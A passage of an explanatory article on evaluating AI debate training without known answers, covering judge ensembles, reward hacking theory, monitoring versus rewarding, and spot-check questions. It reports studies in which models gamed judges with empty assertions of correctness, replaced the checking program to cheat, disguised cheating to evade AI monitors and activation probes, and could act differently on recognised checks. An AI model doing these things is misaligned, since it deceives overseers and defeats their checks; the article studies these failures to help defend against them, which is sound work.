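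They also tried to turn the theory into a guarantee for real arithmetic answers, but with 80 questions for estimating the errors, the guarantee was too wide to be informative. They calculated that a useful one would need about 100,000 pairs of answers.

### A test with five judges

Afrin and Shihab tested averaging by having SmolLM2-360M, a very small model, write 32 answers to each of 120 test questions in school arithmetic. Only about 3% of the answers were right. Five judge models scored the answers, and the researchers compared six rules for choosing one answer to each question.

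| Rule | Questions on which it chose a right answer |
|---|---|
| Best single judge | 9 |
| CARE, which models the hidden causes of shared error | 11 |
| Plain mean | 12 |
| Minimum | 13 |
| Mean with a penalty for disagreement | 13 |
| Weights based on how the judges' errors vary together | 13 |
| Perfect choice | 44 |

None of the rules clearly chose better answers than the plain mean. Three beat it by one question each, which could easily be chance. All of the rules missed most of the right answers available.

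The mean score of five judges picked a right answer 2.8 percentage points more often than the average single judge did, with a 95% interval from 0.3 to 5.8 points. It also reduced the overstatement of the winner's score by 0.107, on a scale where a right answer has a quality of 1 and a wrong one 0. The fall in overstatement is much more certain than the gain in quality. In an earlier comparison by the same researchers, overstatement fell by a third or more as panels grew from one judge to four, while the shortfall in quality fell by only 10–16%. Both tests used weak answering models, so stronger ones could give different results.

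### What combined judges have done under heavier pressure

Researchers first tried this defence on reward models. Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, trained five on the same preference data, changing only the random seed. They compared the mean and the minimum with a rule that penalises disagreement:

reward = mean score − λ × variance of the scores

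In one version, they flipped 25% of the preference labels to imitate disagreement between human raters and used a larger reward model as the true standard. As the number of drafts per question rose to 12,500, selecting by the mean score eventually made the answers worse. Selecting by the minimum score or with the variance penalty prevented this. In reinforcement learning, those two rules also needed a small KL penalty. A single reward model needed a penalty 20 times as large, which noticeably reduced performance.

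These results favour the cautious rules more strongly than the five-judge test does. The larger search may explain the difference. With almost 400 times as many drafts, a developer is more likely to find one that badly fools a single model, which is the kind of error the minimum and the variance penalty can catch.

Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, made the reward models more varied by pretraining five and fine-tuning each five times. On a summarisation task, best-of-n selection with a single reward model beat the starting model 85.3% of the time. Averaging the scores of five models that differed only in fine-tuning raised this to 87.3%, and averaging those of five with different pretraining raised it to 90%.

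Yet the trained models learned tricks that every member rewarded. On requests for help, about 8% of the answers in the preference data were lists, but the trained model wrote lists about half the time. Summaries doubled in length when the reward was for general quality, but became shorter and left out numbers when it was for factual consistency. These shorter summaries resemble a softened objection in debate, because a text with fewer specific claims gives a judge less to find fault with.

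The minimum and the variance penalty do little against such tricks, because no score differs from the rest. For the same reason, a majority vote of five judges did not remove their shared doubt about former states, as Yue and Vance found.

A newer experiment comes closest to testing a combined label-free reward. Rentschler and Roberts (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation*, trained a 4-billion-parameter model on school arithmetic by asking an evaluator whether each answer was correct. The reward was the logarithm of the probability the evaluator gave to "Yes". At first the model acted as its own evaluator, and its accuracy rose from about 30% to over 90%, almost as fast as when it was trained with true answers. When training continued much longer, accuracy collapsed while the reward kept rising, and the solutions filled up with empty phrases asserting that the answer had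 to be correct.

The researchers then averaged the rewards from four evaluators: the model itself and three others from different developers. The reward rose more smoothly, but accuracy still collapsed late in training. Averaging logarithms is a cautious rule because it amounts to multiplying the probabilities. If three evaluators say 99% and one says 1%, the ordinary average is 75%, while this rule gives the equivalent of 31%. The rule therefore strongly rewarded the model for persuading every evaluator, and the model learned stock phrases that most of them accepted.

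Rentschler and Roberts got better results from showing a single evaluator some of the right answers than from adding evaluators. Accuracy stayed stable when the evaluator had answers to 10% of the training problems and declined slightly when it had answers to only 1%. The logarithmic score may explain why so few answers were enough. An evaluator that sees the right answer might give a wrong solution a 0.1% chance of being correct, which scores −6.9. A phrase that increases an unaided evaluator's confidence from 95% to 99% raises the score by only 0.04.

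### From several judges to several kinds of measure

Agreement, consistency and invariance are all calculated from the judges' verdicts, so Afrin and Shihab's argument about shared error applies to them too. If two situations produce the same verdicts, every such measure is the same in both.

The benefit of averaging carries over only when the measures err in different ways. If two measures have errors of equal variance σ² and correlation ρ, their average has error variance

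σ²(1 + ρ) / 2

At ρ = 0.8 the error variance of the average is 0.9σ², so the second measure adds little. With independent errors it is 0.5σ², and at ρ = −0.5 it is 0.25σ². A negative correlation means that when one measure is too high, the other tends to be too low, as happens with invariance and responsiveness when a debater doesn't mention the metro line. Judges who all try to assess quality seldom make opposite mistakes, but developers can choose measures with opposite errors. This is the best argument for mixing kinds of measure instead of adding more judges.

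The correlation between the two measures can change once training starts, because debaters who find a trick that raises both will use it more often. The survey *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (2026) warns that every component added to a reward gives the policy something new to exploit. Rewarding responsiveness, for example, encourages deliberately dull rhetoric.

Averaging also assumes that each score estimates quality, which is reasonable for a judge's score but often wrong for agreement. If the judges' values divide them three to two on the congestion charge, an agreement of 1.0 suggests that the debate left something out, and a high invariance score can't make up for that omission. Developers could reward agreement close to 0.6, but they would need to know that figure in advance.

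Measures also reach their limits at different speeds. In *JudgePanel*, Qian, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained a judge with a reward that combined correctness, the quality of its reasoning, efficiency and format. The format score stopped improving after about 50 steps. Once all outputs score the same on a component, training can't use it to distinguish between them, so the researchers shifted weight towards components still below target. Their correctness score came from labels. If a team without labels used this method on the congestion charge and agreement stayed at 0.6, the team might keep increasing the weight on agreement and so push the debaters to remove a reasonable disagreement.

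The JudgePanel results also show what the correctness score contributes. The table compares three judges on JudgeBench, a set of difficult comparisons.

| Judge | Verdict survived a swap of order | Right in both orders |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-70B | 72.0% | 53.0% |
| CompassJudger2-7B | 75.2% | 49.7% |
| JudgePanel | 82.6% | 68.0% |

Choosing by invariance alone would favour CompassJudger2 over DeepSeek-R1, which was right more often. JudgePanel led in both invariance and accuracy, but its training used labels throughout, so its results are not evidence that a label-free combination would do as well.

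### Limiting each measure instead of maximising it

Developers can also stop rewarding a measure once it reaches a certain level. Moskovitz, Singh and colleagues (2023), in *Confronting Reward Model Overoptimization with Constrained RLHF*, applied this idea to rewards that combine several reward models. Each reward model is a useful guide only up to some score, and Moskovitz and colleagues found that this limit depends on the correlations between the models. They used constrained reinforcement learning, which adjusts each model's weight in the combined reward during training to keep every score within its useful range.

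For debaters with a ceiling on agreement, the reward could be

reward = win + λ × (ceiling − agreement)

The weight λ rises while average agreement is above the ceiling and falls while it is below. *IR³* (2026) proposes a newer version that instead caps an estimate of how much of the reward comes from hacking. If the estimate is accurate, this limits bad behaviour without also limiting good behaviour.

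A ceiling of 0.8 would rule out the pair that plays safe on every question, but debaters could still game it. They could play safe on half the questions, with an agreement of 1.0, and split the judges three to two on the rest, with an agreement of 0.6, for an average of 0.8. Similarly, Wahi argues that limiting how much of a prompt an optimiser may edit doesn't limit how much the model's behaviour changes, because one new line can change it a great deal.

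Setting the ceiling is harder still. In *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* (2025), the researchers set one for a single reward model by training models without any restraint, plotting the results against a gold reward model and choosing the most cautious turning point from several runs. Developers can't find that point without ground truth.

### Why a combination is still one proxy

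In *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022) asked when a proxy is completely safe to optimise. They call a proxy hackable if one policy can score higher than another on the proxy but lower on the true reward. In their example, a robot cleans a house where the attic, the bedroom and the kitchen matter equally. A proxy that counts only the attic and the bedroom is unhackable, because no choice of rooms that scores higher than another on the proxy has a lower true reward. A proxy that counts only the attic is hackable, because it ranks cleaning the attic above cleaning both other rooms.

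The robot has only eight possible choices of rooms, but training can adjust a policy's probabilities by tiny amounts in any direction. Skalse and colleagues prove that when such adjustments are possible, an unhackable proxy must rank all policies exactly as the true reward does, unless one of the two gives every policy the same score.

A policy's average reward is a weighted sum of how often it does each thing, so a proxy with slightly different weights can rise while the true reward falls. Suppose the true reward gives a weight of 1 to both evidence about traffic and evidence about people like the cleaner, while the proxy gives the evidence about people a weight of 0.8. If a debater adds 0.9 units of traffic evidence and drops one unit about the cleaner, the proxy rises by 0.9 − 0.8 = 0.1 and the true reward falls by 1 − 0.9 = 0.1. A proxy weight of 0.99 would leave fewer such trades, but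 only a weight of exactly 1 would eliminate them.

This result still applies when a developer combines several measures. The debaters learn from one number per debate, so the mean, the minimum and the product of the measures are each a single proxy. The same is true of constrained training at any given moment. *Provable Last-Iterate Convergence for Multi-Objective Safe LLM Alignment via Optimistic Primal-Dual* (2026) explains that once the weights on the constraints are fixed, the policy is maximising one weighted sum.

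A developer might instead average each measure over all debates and reward the lowest of the three averages, which is no longer a simple sum over debates. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) takes a more general approach, deriving the theorem of Skalse and colleagues from the slopes of the proxy and the true reward. If a small change to a policy raises the proxy and lowers the true reward, the two rank the old and new policies in opposite orders. The same reasoning applies to the lowest average wherever its slope differs in direction from that of the true reward.

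The theoretical results are more encouraging when developers choose from a fixed list, such as 40 saved checkpoints. Skalse and colleagues prove that any finite set of policies has an unhackable proxy that is neither constant nor a copy of the true ranking. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* adds a missing condition that excludes sets of policies whose behaviour varies along only a single line. But the proof constructs the proxy from the true reward, so a team without ground truth can't use the proof to find such a proxy.

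The theorem is also very strict. A proxy counts as hackable even if it errs only on policies that training would never reach, and Skalse and colleagues stress that a hackable proxy need not lead to hacking. *Correlated Proxies* (2024) proposes a definition closer to what developers care about. The proxy must correlate with the true reward under the original policy, and optimising it counts as hacking only if the resulting policy earns less true reward than the original. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) describes this definition as less strict than that of Skalse and colleagues.

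By that standard, a combination can be worth using even though it is hackable. Suppose judges reached 65 correct verdicts with the original debaters in the 100-question example. Selecting on agreement, consistency and invariance would pick the pair that plays safe, and correct verdicts would fall to 55. Adding responsiveness would raise them to 75, as long as no debater had learned to invent figures. If one had, both the mean and the product would pick that debater's pair, and correct verdicts would fall to 50.

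## Using the measures to monitor training instead of rewarding them

Developers could also leave the label-free measures out of the reward. They would train the debaters only to win, and at intervals they would compute agreement, consistency, invariance and responsiveness, discarding the run if the scores looked wrong. Because the debaters would not be rewarded for raising these scores, a good score would be better evidence of a good debate than if they were.

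Matt MacDermott makes this case in *Validating against a misalignment detector is very different* (2025), using an invented example about AI alignment (whether a model pursues the aims its developers intended). In the example, 10% of a developer's training methods produce an aligned model. A test passes 90% of aligned models and 10% of misaligned ones, but a misaligned model can learn to pass with a tiny change to its parameters. If the developer penalises failure during training, misaligned models will probably learn to pass, so a model that passes still has a 10% chance of being aligned. If the developer tests only finished models and discards those that fail, 9 aligned and 9 misaligned models out of every 100 pass, so a model that passes has a 50% chance of being aligned. That chance is much lower when aligned models are rare and the test is weak. If 1% of models are aligned and they are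 only twice as likely to pass as misaligned ones, it is about 2%.

A reply, *When is it better to train on the alignment proxy*, objects that training on a test can also make good models more common. It uses Bayes' rule:

odds that a passing model is good = odds before the test × (pass rate of good models / pass rate of bad models)

If training on the test makes every model pass, the last ratio is 1. In MacDermott's example, training on the test would then be better only if it raised the share of aligned models from 10% to more than 50%. According to the reply, such gains are possible when a test is hard to fake early in training and the values a model learns early tend to last. *Should We Train Against (CoT) Monitors?* also tentatively favours using more such proxies in training, but acknowledges that this partly rewards hidden misbehaviour. OpenAI monitors its models' written reasoning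 for reward hacking and tries to avoid strong optimisation pressure on it, so that the reasoning stays informative.

Empty debates can score perfectly on agreement, consistency and invariance, so there is little reason to expect that rewarding debaters on these measures would make good debates more common. This is a reason to keep the measures out of the reward.

### What a held-out measure can detect

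A held-out measure reveals gaming only if the trick that wins debates also lowers the measure. Suppose the opponent of the congestion charge learns to bluff in the last speech, when nobody can reply. Swapping the speaking order will then change more verdicts, so invariance will fall. But if the debater invents figures that every judge trusts, the scores will rise and monitoring them won't reveal the trick.

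A team can also monitor signals other than the verdicts, such as the results of cross-play or the length of the judge's explanations, which shrank in Kenton and colleagues' baseline.

Another option is to monitor with a reserve judge that isn't used in training, but tricks learned on one judge often work on others. In *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL*, Wong, Engels and Nanda (2026) trained a coding model while an AI judge checked its work for cheating. The judge's accuracy fell by 43% in three of the runs, and the accuracy of three other judges that the model had never trained against fell by 30–34%.

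*Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?* (Wang, 2026) found that wrong answers that had fooled a small, weak Qwen judge in training rarely fooled a Llama judge, while those that had fooled larger Qwen judges fooled the Llama judge somewhat more often. A reserve judge is therefore most useful against tricks that exploit one judge's peculiarities.

### Choosing the best of twenty protocols

Even if a measure stays out of the reward, researchers can turn it into a target by using it to choose protocols, prompts or checkpoints. Suppose a team tries twenty protocols and keeps the one with the highest invariance. The protocols' true invariance averages 0.80, with a standard deviation of 0.03. The team estimates each one from its own set of n debates, so the noise variance is about 0.8 × 0.2 / n. If both the true values and the noise are normally distributed, then

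expected top score = 0.80 + 1.87 × √(true variance + noise variance)

winner's expected true invariance = 0.80 + 1.87 × true variance / √(true variance + noise variance)

The factor 1.87 is the expected value of the largest of twenty draws from a standard normal distribution. The last column of the table also assumes that accuracy varies between protocols with a standard deviation of 3 percentage points and has a correlation of −0.3 with invariance. The correlation is negative because some protocols are invariant only by discouraging evidence.

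| Debates per protocol | Winner's measured invariance | Winner's true invariance | Change in accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.92 | 0.83 | −0.8 points |
| 200 | 0.88 | 0.84 | −1.2 points |
| 800 | 0.86 | 0.85 | −1.5 points |

More debates make the invariance score more accurate, but they also lead the team to choose a worse protocol, because it gets better at finding protocols that discourage evidence. If the correlation were +0.3, the losses in the last column would be gains of the same size. Nobody can tell which case applies without known answers. Afrin and Shihab's selection bound limits how much the winner's score can overstate its quality, but the team can't use it to determine whether invariance is worth selecting for.

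Hu and Tang (2026), in *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, measured how noise affects a similar process. Qwen models repeatedly rewrote their own instructions, and a program kept each rewrite that scored better on a small set of labelled questions. After the first round, only 4–39% of the rewrites were real improvements. The final score overstated accuracy on other questions by 13–20 percentage points when the set had 16 questions, and by 1–5 points when it had 256. Stricter rules for accepting a rewrite did not reliably help.

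Scoring the first and last instructions on 64 fresh questions made the reported gain unbiased on average, although individual estimates were still off by about 6 points. The team with twenty protocols could also score the winning protocol's invariance on fresh debates, but invariance would still be an imperfect measure of accuracy.

*More Convincing, Not More Correct* (2026) reports an experiment that shows how large the mismatch can be. For each coding problem, an AI judge chose among 16 programs. Compared with taking a single program, the share of chosen programs that really worked rose only from 27% to 29%, while the gap between the share the judge passed and the share that worked grew from 20 to 59 percentage points.

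MacDermott's 50% figure applies to a developer who accepts the first model that passes a fixed test. As he acknowledges, researchers usually look for the highest score and use earlier scores to decide what to try next. A team could stay closer to his example by setting a pass mark in advance and adopting the first protocol that reaches it.

### Predicting which trick a model will find

Developers may be able to find a judge's weak points before training starts. Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026), in *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, studied 14 known tricks, such as answering with a single "{" or claiming that the answer is correct without working it out. They predicted that a model would first exploit the trick with the highest exposure:

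exposure = responses per training step × share that use the trick × chance that the judge accepts it

With 256 responses per step, a trick that appears in 2% of responses and fools the judge 60% of the time earns about three rewards per step. A trick that appears in only 0.5% of responses but fools the judge 90% of the time earns about one.

The researchers trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on mathematics, with judges that could see a reference answer. The model almost never used the tricks on its own, so the researchers first added examples of them to its fine-tuning data. In 12 of the 36 main runs, the model learned to exploit the judge. The trick it exploited first had the highest exposure in all 12 runs, but the highest acceptance rate in only 6. In ten further runs, for which the researchers recorded predictions in advance, exposure correctly predicted the first trick in nine.

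No trick with an exposure below 1.92 took hold in the main runs. When Lyu and colleagues used this level as an alarm with three new judges, it was right in 8 of 9 runs and gave a false alarm in the other. It would have given more false alarms on easy problems, where some tricks had exposures as high as 9.4 but none took hold. On hard problems, a trick is often the only response in its group to earn a reward, so training reinforces it more strongly. The method also doesn't predict which trick will replace the first one later in training.

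A team could adapt this test to debate without an answer key. It could insert an invented forecast or a confident but empty closing line into finished speeches, measure how many votes each addition wins, and count how often the untrained debaters produce something similar. The test would work only for tricks the team had already thought of.

### How quickly and how deeply judges fail

Wang studied how far and how fast training exploits a judge that cannot see the right answer. Two small models, with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters, learned school arithmetic from eight judges in 12 combinations. Wang measured the depth of exploitation as

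(share of wrong answers accepted now − share accepted at the start) / (1 − share accepted at the start)

One judge with 3 billion parameters accepted about 27% of the smaller model's wrong answers at the start and 86% later, so the depth was about 0.8. Average accuracy on other problems rose by no more than 4 percentage points in any combination. Training on true answers raised the larger model's accuracy by 5.4 points.

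Exploitation was shallower when the judge was better at telling right answers from wrong ones before training. Wang measured this ability by the area under the curve (AUC), the chance that the judge scores a random right answer above a random wrong one. The correlation between AUC and the depth of exploitation was −0.69.

How quickly a model exploits its judge is harder to explain. In one planned comparison, the model with the larger capability disadvantage fooled its judge 3.5 times sooner, which counts against the theory that speed depends on how much more capable the judge is than the model. With only 12 combinations, Wang could not determine whether the capability gap or the judge's AUC mattered more.

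Wang also looked for a better early warning and chose, from eight candidates, the one that best predicted depth in eight combinations. Its correlation was 0.95, compared with 0.76 for AUC. On three new judges, it ordered two of the three pairs correctly, while AUC ordered all three correctly. Three judges are too few to show which is better, but a warning sign chosen as the best of several may have scored highest partly by luck. AUC, like the Model Collapse Step, requires known answers.

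### Finding when the hacking began

Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, studied judges that score open-ended answers against a written list of criteria. They gave one judge a known bias by adding a 0.5 bonus for a feature such as self-praise or particular words. They also recorded the score without the bonus and hid it from the model and the detectors. A 4-billion-parameter model learned to exploit the bias in six of eight runs.

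The hacking began anywhere from step 68 to step 478, and tended to begin sooner when the favoured feature already appeared more often in good answers. If the same holds for debaters, they may quickly learn to overuse exact figures, because good arguments often contain them.

The researchers then tested whether several detectors could find when the hacking began, using only the answers and the visible scores. The best detector, an AI agent that compared answers from different stages of training, caught all six cases. Four of its estimates fell within the range the researchers considered reasonable, and the other two were 5 and 6 steps early. A simpler monitor that read sampled answers one step at a time missed three cases. Two general coding agents each raised one alarm much too early, one by 180 steps and the other by 302.

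Wang and colleagues report no detector results for the two runs without hacking, so the detector's false alarm rate is unknown. The method is still promising for debate, because a team could compare early and late transcripts without knowing the right verdicts.

### Penalising what a monitor catches

When a monitor raises an alarm, developers may want to use the monitor to correct the training, which puts it back into the reward. Wong and colleagues tested this with a coding model that could cheat by replacing the program that checked its work. They penalised the model whenever an AI judge or a probe of its internal activations detected cheating, but the model still learned to cheat in most runs.

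The model learned to make its cheating look legitimate. It added an explanation after the code in 5% of cheating answers without a judge and 29% with one. All four judges tested had similar accuracy before training, but the more capable ones stayed more accurate during it.

Monitors that made mistakes at random worked as well as or better than real monitors with similar accuracy, because the model could not learn a pattern in their mistakes. A successful cheat earned 3.5 points, minus 3 if it was caught, so against a randomly wrong monitor with 90% accuracy it earned 3.5 − 0.9 × 3 = 0.8 on average. An honest attempt earned about 1.25, even after occasional false penalties. The researchers had to create these monitors by flipping true labels, so a team judging the congestion charge could not use them, because it has no true labels to flip.

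Stronger penalties suppressed more cheating but also gave the model a stronger incentive to evade the monitor. Discarding flagged answers instead of penalising them stopped the model from changing its internal activations to evade the probe, though the model could still cheat in other ways. In a medical chat task, Wong and colleagues combined easier problems, a stronger judge and a lower alarm threshold, which catches more cheating but also causes more false alarms. Together, these changes reduced the rate at which the model agreed with patients' wrong diagnoses by 23 percentage points without making its answers less accurate.

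The four studies needed ground truth at different stages.

| Study | Evidence about false alarms | Where the researchers needed ground truth |
|---|---|---|
| Lyu and colleagues | One in nine runs with new judges | The judges saw reference answers, and the researchers used true answers to confirm exploitation |
| Wang | Not tested as an alarm | To calculate AUC and the depth of exploitation |
| Wang and colleagues | None from runs without hacking | To evaluate the detector, but not to run it |
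| Wong and colleagues | Aimed to flag 5% of honest answers | To set the judge's threshold and measure success |

### Mixing in questions with known answers

Developers can mix questions with known answers into training as spot checks, which can help keep the training tied to correct answers. They could hide the answers from the debaters and the judge and use them only to monitor accuracy, or they could also reward debaters for answering correctly.

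Monitoring requires a fairly large set of questions. A team needs roughly 600 at each stage for a drop in accuracy from about 75% to 70% to be twice its standard error. Fewer questions are enough to notice a collapse in accuracy.

If the anchors also carry a reward, developers have to decide how often to use them. Gao, Wright and Leyton-Brown calculate this for students who grade essays, and their reasoning can be adapted to debaters. Let p be the chance that a debate is a check. On a checked debate, honest arguing earns D more than gaming. On an unchecked debate, gaming earns g more, and honest arguing always has an extra cost c, such as a larger KL penalty. Gaming stops paying when

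p × D > (1 − p) × g + c

or

p > (g + c) / (g + D)

Suppose a checked debater receives 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. An honest debater is right 80% of the time and a gaming debater 50%, so D = 0.3. Let g = 0.2 when unchecked debates are rewarded for judge agreement, and let c = 0.02.

| Reward on unchecked debates | Weight of a check | Minimum share of checked debates |
|---|---|---|
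| Judge agreement | 1 | 44% |
| Judge agreement | 10 | 7% |
| Fixed amount | 1 | 7% |
| Fixed amount | 10 | 0.7% |

A fixed reward requires fewer checks because gaming then earns nothing extra on unchecked debates. Gao and colleagues also point out that when students are rewarded for matching each other and everyone else coordinates on a shortcut, a student who starts grading honestly loses that reward, so the checks have to make up for the loss.

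Checking fewer debates also gives the debaters less to learn from. With a fixed reward and checks on 7% of debates, only about four debates in a batch of 64 affect training. Giving each check ten times the weight doesn't add information, and it makes the updates depend heavily on a few questions. These thresholds also show only which behaviour gets more reward, not whether training will produce it.

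### When debaters can recognise a check

The calculation assumes that debaters can't recognise which questions are checked and that they argue the same way on all questions. Gao and colleagues make the same assumption about students. But a debater can easily tell a mathematics problem from a debate about the congestion charge. It could learn to argue carefully about mathematics but keep using invented figures about traffic, and its accuracy on the anchors would stay high.

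Easy anchor questions are especially unreliable for monitoring. Lyu and colleagues found exploitation only in runs on hard problems. Wong and colleagues found that all unmonitored runs on the hardest problems learned to cheat, compared with 60% on the easiest. Adding easy questions to training may therefore reduce gaming, but good results on those questions don't show how debaters behave on harder ones.

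Better anchors would resemble the contested questions. Developers could use past forecasts about other cities' traffic charges, provided the debaters have not seen the results. They could then train a classifier to tell the anchors from the other questions using only the text the debaters receive. If the classifier succeeds, the debaters could probably learn to tell them apart too. If it fails, that is weaker evidence that the debaters couldn't, since they may detect a difference the classifier missed.

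Developers could also compare how debaters argue on the two kinds of question. If responsiveness is 0.7 on the anchors and 0.2 on the contested questions, the debaters may be saving their evidence for the anchors. The difference could also arise because the contested questions depend less on facts.

### What an experimenter could report

Experimenters who publish a label-free score could report its value before and after optimisation, and how much optimisation took place in between. That includes the number of training steps, the KL distance from the starting model, and the number of drafts, checkpoints and protocols compared. Before training starts, they should also name at least one measure that they won't use to make any choice.

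In this invented example, a team trains debaters for 2,000 steps, to a KL distance of 15. It compares 20 protocols and 40 checkpoints by judge agreement, then measures them all again on new debates.

| Measure | Role | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge agreement | Used to choose the protocol and checkpoint | 0.72 | 0.91 |
| Accuracy on 600 anchors | Monitoring only | 74% | 73% |
| Responsiveness on contested questions | Monitoring only | 0.68 | 0.31 |

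If the team reported only agreement, the training would look like a success. The fall in responsiveness suggests that evidence now has less influence on the verdicts. The steady accuracy on the anchors doesn't rule this out, because the debaters may recognise those questions. If the team changes the protocol to restore responsiveness, it has started to select on that measure too, and its next report will need another measure it has not yet used.
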